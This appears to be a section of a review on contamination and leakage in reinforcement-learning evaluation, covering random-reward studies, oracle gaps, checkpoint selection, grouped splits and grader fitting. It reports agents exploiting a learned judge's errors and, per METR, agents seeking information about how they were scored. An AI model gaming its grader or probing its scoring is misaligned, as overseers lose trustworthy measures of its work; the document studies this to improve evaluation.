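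With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on the held-out problems. Its average reward eventually exceeded the untrained model's reward when the experimenters kept the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which shrank when the expressions grew from five steps to ten. When the experimenters inverted the reward, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

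The result with correct rewards is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a general skill, because memorising 700 expressions is of little use on 300 others. It is weaker evidence about why random rewards helped on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues conclude that the cause was contamination, since the gain disappeared on clean problems, but the two tests also differ in other ways. MATH-500 consists of short problems in algebra, geometry and other subjects, which the model can often solve by choosing a better method, while the generated problems require a long series of exact calculations. An answer that is 1% off also counts as wrong on MATH-500 but earns almost half the reward on the arithmetic.

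A closer comparison would use new problems of the same kind as MATH-500. AIME 2025 is nearer to this, and the gains from random rewards were small there, which supports Wu and colleagues, but it has only 30 problems and is much harder. Experimenters could also sort the MATH-500 problems by whether the untrained model can complete them. If contamination explains the gain from random rewards, most of the gain should come from the problems the model can complete. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead treats problems as leaked if the model goes from getting them wrong to getting them right during training. This can't settle the question, because a model that had learned something general would also get more problems right.

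### Can noise teach a model anything?

A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from how the algorithm responds to noise. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of a token. With the usual setting, the new probability can be at most 1.2 times the old one. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches its limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't restrict its increase. Over many updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, whether that is Python or a remembered answer. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance.

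In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

Chen and colleagues also dispute the contamination account. In their experiments, random rewards improved a Llama model that had been trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, but produced no similar gain in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated. (Shao and colleagues did see the 1.5B model improve, though more slowly than the larger one.) However, Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The experiments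 therefore show that the effect is not limited to Qwen models, but they don't show that it occurs without contamination.

In their own explanation, random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n_c$ of *G* solutions are correct, a coin toss costs the correct solutions an expected

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

of the advantage that accurate rewards would have given them. With 16 solutions, this loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula favours very weak models as much as very strong ones. And the expected loss is always exactly equal to the advantage under accurate rewards, which leaves an average of zero. This might explain why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they improve.

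The best evidence that contamination is not the full explanation came in autumn 2026. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training on newly generated school arithmetic problems. At the end of the main pretraining phase, the model solved 2.5% of them. Training with correct rewards then added 79.5 percentage points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. The next saved version came from early in "mid-training", when developers add selected high-quality and task-focused text. It solved 13.5% at the start, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

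The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across 12 model versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, with a gain of more than 10 points in only three. Random rewards did not reliably improve a model, but large gains on new problems did occur.

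In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve, and again gave random rewards. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real test problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Identifying the best run requires the answer key, so a user should not expect 68.5%. Still, a model that improves this much without seeing a real question during training must be getting better at using a skill it already had. Mao and colleagues say it may simply have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

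So random rewards can apparently bring out a general skill as well as remembered answers, and a gain from them does not show that a model has memorised. The new arithmetic problems rule out leaked test questions, but the model may well have become familiar with this type of problem through the task-focused text in mid-training. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and other uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task, which also suggests that the match between model and task matters. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

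### Training on the test split

Another way to look for memorising is to train on the test problems deliberately. In 2026, a different group led by a researcher named Chen did this in a paper for the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another on its test split, then scored both on the test split. The second copy is the "oracle". Written as a simple difference, their Oracle Performance Gap is

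$$\text{OPG} = R(\pi_{oracle}, C_{test}) - R(\pi_{train}, C_{test}).$$

This gap compares two policies on the same problems, so, unlike with the ordinary generalisation gap, it doesn't matter whether the test split is harder than the training split. For the lookup table in the apple task, the gap would be 0.5, since a table built from the test pictures scores 1.0 on them and one built from the training pictures scores 0.5. The counting agent's gap would be zero.

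On MATH, the larger collection that includes MATH-500, a model with seven billion weights scored 68.80% before reinforcement learning. The two copies scored 74.04% and 74.00% afterwards, so training on the test problems themselves brought no measurable advantage. The researchers interpret such small gaps as a sign that the benchmark can no longer distinguish good methods from bad ones, because a model can already learn nearly everything the test split requires from the training split.

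Reinforcement learning may also be a poor way to store answers. Training never shows the model the answer key. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 1% chance of success, all 16 will fail about 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that problem. If it nearly always succeeds, it has little left to learn. A method like this could have a gap near zero between training and test scores even when the test set has nothing in common with the training set.

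The supervised results help to separate these explanations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains directly on written solutions, including the answers, and the gap between the two copies was larger than with reinforcement learning. If the test split were merely redundant, the supervised copy trained on the training split should also have done about as well as its oracle. The larger gap therefore suggests that the training method matters, and that models memorise fewer answers under reinforcement learning.

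The supervised comparison on HeadQA, a set of medical examination questions, should not count towards this conclusion. The supervised oracle, which was trained on the test questions, scored exactly the same as the untrained model, so it had evidently not learned their answers. Any positive gap on HeadQA must mean that training on the other split made the model worse, which is not evidence of memorising.

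Pretraining could also shrink the gap, because a base model already trained on both splits may gain little from seeing the test problems again. Qwen's completions show that this is a real possibility for MATH. To measure how much a model can memorise during reinforcement learning, an experimenter could assign new problems arbitrary answers from a short list and reward the model for matching them. As in the random-reward mazes, a high score could then come only from memory.

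The same study grouped test problems by their distance from the training problems to see whether performance fell on less familiar ones. Each group has only 80 problems, so a drop of 2.5 points amounts to two problems. By the formula used earlier for game levels, the margin of error for 80 problems is about ±15 points, so a drop of that size is almost no evidence of whether the model relies on similar training problems.

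### Does supervised tuning memorise?

The contrast with supervised training fits the claim in the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task, and changed either the rules or the appearance of each task between training and test.

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model has to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the rule test. For the visual test, the model trained on black suits and then saw red ones. In the navigation task, V-IRL, it follows directions through city streets. The rule test replaced compass directions such as "north" with relative ones such as "left", and the visual test moved from New York to other cities. These are the scores on the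 changed versions, in per cent:

| Change at test | Before further training | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text only) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Type of direction (text only) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Card colours | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, while supervised tuning lowered them. Reinforcement learning's advantage was large in navigation, but the reinforcement-trained model still failed 85% of the time in the card game with new values.

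The word "memorizes" can mislead here, because a model can fail under changed rules without having stored its training examples. A model that correctly counts every king as 10 in thousands of new hands has learned a general rule, but it will fail when a king is worth 13. A navigation model that picks the right direction but answers "north" when the task now requires "left" will also score close to zero. Chu and colleagues write that supervised tuning seems to memorise the training rules, which is different from memorising exemplars. The coin agents made a similar mistake when they ran past a moved coin. To find out whether supervised tuning had stored individual hands, an experimenter would need to test the tuned model on new hands with the old card values.

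Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that had already had some supervised tuning, so they did not fully separate the two methods. They found that this first stage was necessary to make the model's output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work. Their results therefore favour adding reinforcement learning after supervised tuning, rather than replacing supervised tuning with it.

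*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) questions whether the learning method causes the difference. It looks for the cause in the training data, and narrows the gap by filtering the examples used for supervised tuning. GRPO already does some filtering, since problems that the model always or never solves have no effect on it. The paper also notes that in relatively small models, supervised tuning on a stronger model's solutions can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning can use very different kinds of data, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.

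Some of the apparent generalisation may also come from learning the answer format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement on unfamiliar subjects this explains. The share could be large, since the chat template alone changes Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 22 points without any training. Experimenters can check by giving the untrained model a few worked examples in the required format, or by having people mark a sample of the answers that the automatic grader rejected.

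## How information about the test reaches training

A test score can be too high even when the agent has never trained on a test exemplar. Pretrained visual features and benchmark problems in pretraining text, both described earlier, can cause this. Information about the test can also leak later, when designers choose between agents, divide the data, build a grader or run the test.

### Choosing the winner on the test levels

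A training project produces many candidate agents because designers try different hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each weight change) and save checkpoints (copies of the weights from different moments in training). If they score all the candidates on the test levels and report the best one, they partly select for luck.

Suppose 20 agents are equally good, each with a 50% chance of solving any test level. On 50 levels, each agent solves 25 on average, but the best of the 20 solves 31.6 on average, or 63%. The chance that at least one of them solves 30 or more is 88%. On fresh levels, the winner's average drops back to 50%. For *K* equally good agents with success rate *p* and *n* test levels, the expected inflation is roughly

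$$c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad c_5 \approx 1.16,\quad c_{20} \approx 1.87,\quad c_{100} \approx 2.51.$$

With a true success rate of 50%, the expected best scores, in per cent, are these:

| Agents compared | 50 test levels | 200 test levels | 1,000 test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| 20 | 63 | 57 | 53 |
| 100 | 68 | 59 | 54 |

The calculation assumes that the agents succeed and fail independently. If they all solved exactly the same levels, they would have the same score, and picking the best would add nothing. Real agents fall between these two cases.

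Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in Orcetra, their own program for finding good machine-learning models automatically. Orcetra tried dozens of models on each dataset, scored every one on the test data and reported the best. It also typically ran for twice its time limit. After Zhang and Zhao fixed both errors, Orcetra's win rate against two rival programs fell from 59.4% to 34.3% on the datasets they re-ran. Selecting models by their test scores accounted for 4.8 points of the drop, and unequal computing time for most of the rest. This selection inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard bound would allow, because all the models were scored on the same test data and chance therefore mostly affected their scores in the same way.

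In reinforcement learning, luck also enters through training, since the same settings can produce a good agent with one random seed and a poor one with another. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO on Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upwards. They then tried the chosen settings with new seeds. The table shows the average penalty, so lower is better:

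| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

The settings found by DEHB, an automatic tuning program, did three to six times worse on new seeds, and tuning on more seeds didn't help. The drop was much smaller with simple random search. DEHB tries more settings with the same amount of compute by running many of them only briefly, which may give it more chances to pick one that did well by luck. On the Procgen game Bigfish, another tuning method did about five times worse on new seeds. Eimer and colleagues recommended using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget.

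Researchers who train language models face the same problem with checkpoints. According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), most papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards don't report how the checkpoint was chosen. In its experiments, picking the best checkpoint added 1.7 to 2.0 points on average over taking one from a fixed point in training, and the selection rule used changed the order of some close results.

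Some of that gain may be real, because an agent can get worse during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues found in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the usual choices (the final policy or the best of a few periodic evaluations) can fall well short of the best policy in a training run. Designers therefore have good reason to select a policy, provided they use separate data. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way to measure how much of the gain is luck. The experimenter chooses a checkpoint using half of the questions and scores it on both halves. Any extra gain on the half used for selection is "same-item optimism".

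Two language-model projects selected checkpoints without using the test data. *AIPO* (2026) set aside part of the training data, scored every method on it every ten training steps, and applied the same selection rule to all of them. *PragReST* (2026) generated new questions for choosing checkpoints and discarded any that also appeared in training.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) chose checkpoints using 96 problems from each of two benchmarks, then reported scores on the full benchmarks, so the selection and test problems overlapped. It disclosed the possible bias and also reported scores without those problems. Since 96 problems are about a fifth of MATH-500, inflating the score on them by 10 points would raise the full score by only about 2 points.

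Selection can also happen across a whole field, as researchers keep the designs that do well on a popular benchmark. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, looked for this in CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm is given five tasks in a row. The official test always starts the blocks in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues varied the positions within the range used in training, a recent policy called X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks instead of 4.17, and two older policies also got worse. Drawing new task sequences from the official generator changed the averages by at most 0.11. The policies had apparently specialised in the narrow test conditions without memorising particular sequences, so testing on new sequences alone would not have revealed the problem.

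### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

If a robotics laboratory records ten episodes in each of 100 kitchens and holds out a random tenth of all episodes for testing, each test episode will have, on average, about eight training episodes from the same kitchen. Gao and colleagues point out that success on new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera position does not show that a robot can cope with different ones.

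Jiang and colleagues showed how much training under conditions close to the test can help. The SimplerEnv benchmark tests robot policies in simulation and doesn't restrict their training data. That data usually comes from real robots, so a high score appears to show that a policy can handle the difference between real robots and simulation. Jiang and colleagues instead recorded 120 simulated demonstrations for each task, under conditions very close to the official test, and trained a separate small network on each task. Together these networks succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with a published 92 for X-VLA, which is about 40 times the size of each network and had much broader training.

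On LIBERO, another robot benchmark, they tested a small network that cannot read instructions. It identifies each task by its number and looks up what it learned for that number. On three of the benchmark's four parts, it came within one percentage point of the best published result. The network still has to control the arm, but it handles instructions like the lookup table in the apple task. A high LIBERO score is therefore not evidence that a policy understands instructions, although other high-scoring policies may understand them.

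The remedy is to split by group, putting everything from one kitchen or one code repository on the same side. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this for four kinds of task in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. In their coding tasks, an agent must fix a fault in a software project. These 11,218 tasks come from 93 repositories, or about 121 per repository, so a random split would put nearly every repository on both sides. They instead assigned 72 repositories to training and held out the other 21. For research questions, they kept exact and near-duplicates on the same side. For machine-learning projects, they withheld whole families of related tasks.

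Splitting by group leaves fewer independent test cases than there are tasks. The coding test's 128 tasks come from only ten repositories. The formula used earlier for game levels gives a margin of error of ±12 points for 128 independent tasks. If tasks from the same repository always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be ±43 points or more. The machine-learning test avoids this problem by taking one task from each of 128 families.

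When tasks are generated, the experimenter can use separate sets of values for the training and test tasks. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find security weaknesses on Linux computers, using tasks from ten generators. Each generator fills in details such as program names, passwords and file locations from a pool of possible values. For one type of weakness, the training pool had 24 programs and the held-out pool had three others. An audit found no overlap between the training and held-out pools for any generator.

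Normann and colleagues chose checkpoints and hyperparameters using only generated tasks, and kept a separate benchmark of 12 scenarios for the final test. They also removed the benchmark's specific values from the generators and rejected any training example that contained one. Ten of the scenarios were new instances of familiar kinds of weakness, and one belonged to a kind withheld from training. The final model failed only on the withheld kind.

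### Chance repeats of a seed

If training and test levels both come from random seeds, the same seed could turn up twice. Each Procgen game has 2³² possible levels, according to a reply in the competition's forum thread *Do evalution levels appear in training phase?*. With 200 different training seeds, the chance that a randomly drawn test seed matches one of them is

$$\frac{200}{2^{32}} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-8},$$

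or about 1 in 21 million. Even with 1,000 test seeds, the chance of any match is about 1 in 21,000, and a single match would change the share of levels solved by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Careless seed numbering is a more realistic danger. A programmer who trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds 0 to 999 has included every training level in the test. Different seeds can also produce the same level. If a simple generator had only 1,000 equally likely layouts, 200 training seeds would cover about 181 of them, so about 18% of test levels generated from new seeds would repeat a training layout. Experimenters should therefore compare the levels as well as the seeds.

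### Graders fitted to the evaluation

When a learned model supplies the reward, information about the test can reach the agent through that model's training data. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model rates each attempt on seven scales, and a small statistical model combines the ratings into one score. Wan and colleagues fitted the small model on the same three benchmarks on which they reported the judge's accuracy.

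To estimate the effect, they divided the attempts into five parts and scored each part with a version of the judge fitted on the other four. The judge's F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and false successes, fell from 76.6 to 75.9 on one benchmark and from 85.1 to 84.6 on another, but rose from 74.2 to 75.8 on the third. The leak made little difference, probably because a small model with seven inputs can't store many individual answers.

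For reinforcement learning, they fitted another version on about 1,000 attempts by untrained agents in the same environments. The labels came from the programmed rules that would later score the test. As a check, they trained one agent with the version not fitted on those attempts. Its test success rate was 36.5%, compared with 38.8% for the agent trained with the version fitted on them and about 30.4% for an agent rewarded directly by the rules. Results from repeated runs typically differ by a few points, so the 2.3-point difference between the two versions may be due to chance.

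An agent can also learn to exploit its grader's mistakes. When Wan and colleagues trained agents with an older judge, CUAJudge, the share of training attempts that the judge accepted rose by 30.1 percentage points, but the share that passed the programmed rules rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points. The rules can also be wrong, so some of the difference may be successes that the rules missed. But if CUAJudge had also scored the final test, the agents would have appeared to improve far more than they did under the rules. Gao and colleagues advise against evaluating the final policy with a judge that supplied the training reward, and recommend using an independent judge, different sensors or a sample of human labels instead.

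### Withheld facts in rewarded reasoning

A language model that reasons before answering can practise withheld material without seeing a test question. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of facts about invented categories. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions about one set to see whether the model would also get better at drawing conclusions from the other. Because the model had already learned both sets, it could mention a fact from the withheld set while reasoning about a training question. If the final answer was right, the reward would make the whole reasoning trace more likely, including that fact.

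To prevent this, Chaudhry and colleagues began the questions about each set with a different phrase, which kept the model's reasoning to the matching set. The withheld set also had different names and some different properties, so remembering the structure of the first set was not enough.

They took no such precaution in another experiment, in which the model had to name a fictional celebrity from a description. They believe leakage did not affect the score, because the model scored about as well on a comparable test with the withheld set. That is weak evidence, since the two tests used different facts. In a sample trace from this experiment, the model goes through more than 20 other celebrities and their descriptions before reaching the right one. Rewarded traces in training could easily have included the test names in the same way.

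A different leak probably did affect one of their comparison methods, which used a language model to write extra training examples from the full dataset. On questions that simply reversed a fact, this method did better than reasoning, most likely because some generated examples were exact copies of test questions. The advantage disappeared on the withheld set, for which nobody had generated examples. Anyone who adds generated data to a training set should therefore compare that data with the test questions.

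### Memory that outlasts a test item

An agent with frozen weights can still carry information from one test item to the next in its notes, files or hidden state. Suppose ten test tasks come from one code repository, and an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task with no notes and a 60% chance once it has notes from an earlier task. It averages 57% over the ten tasks if it keeps its notes, and 30% if the experimenter deletes them after each task. The 30% figure better predicts how it will do in an unfamiliar repository. G-Memory's gain on a stream of software tasks, described earlier, likewise disappeared on held-out tasks.

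Luo and colleagues give the agent a new private workspace for every test episode and delete it afterwards, so the agent can use its notes throughout a long task but can't pass them on to the next one. They also keep the grader's files out of the agent's reach. This matters because an agent may look for them. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a July evaluation had sought information about how they were scored.

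### What a report must state

Readers can only check a split if the report describes it in enough detail. In their section on experimental protocols, Gao and colleagues ask researchers to state what training covered, where the pretraining data came from, how they selected checkpoints and what the agent could use or change during the test. Eimer and colleagues add the tuning seeds, test seeds and tuning budget. The leaks described above call for a few further details:

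| What to state | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Which factors the split withholds, and which values of them appeared in training | Whether the test supports the claimed kind of generalisation |
| Sources of pretraining data, by category | Whether the agent may have met similar material before |
| Seeds or item lists for training, tuning and testing, and any search for duplicates | Whether the sets overlap |
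| The rule for choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints, and the number of candidates | How far selection may have inflated the score |
| What data the grader was fitted on, and whether it also supplied the reward | Whether the agent could have learned the grader's errors |
| Access to demonstrations, memory and weight changes during the test, and when each resets | How much the agent could learn while being tested |
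| The number of independent groups, the attempts allowed per item and the margin of error | Whether a difference could be chance |

If an agent adapts during the test, Gao and colleagues recommend reporting its results with and without adaptation separately. They also calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, far more than many robot experiments include. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends comparing algorithms only on the evaluation environments, which should ideally be separate from the training environments.

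Reports should also describe departures from the planned split. Luo and colleagues' final training run included 24 tasks from a repository outside the original 72. They disclose this and state that the repository is not in the evaluation pool, so readers can see that the change did not spoil the test.

Publishing the test seeds lets later designers tune on them. If the levels come from a generator, the experimenter can publish the seeds after scoring and draw new ones for the next comparison.
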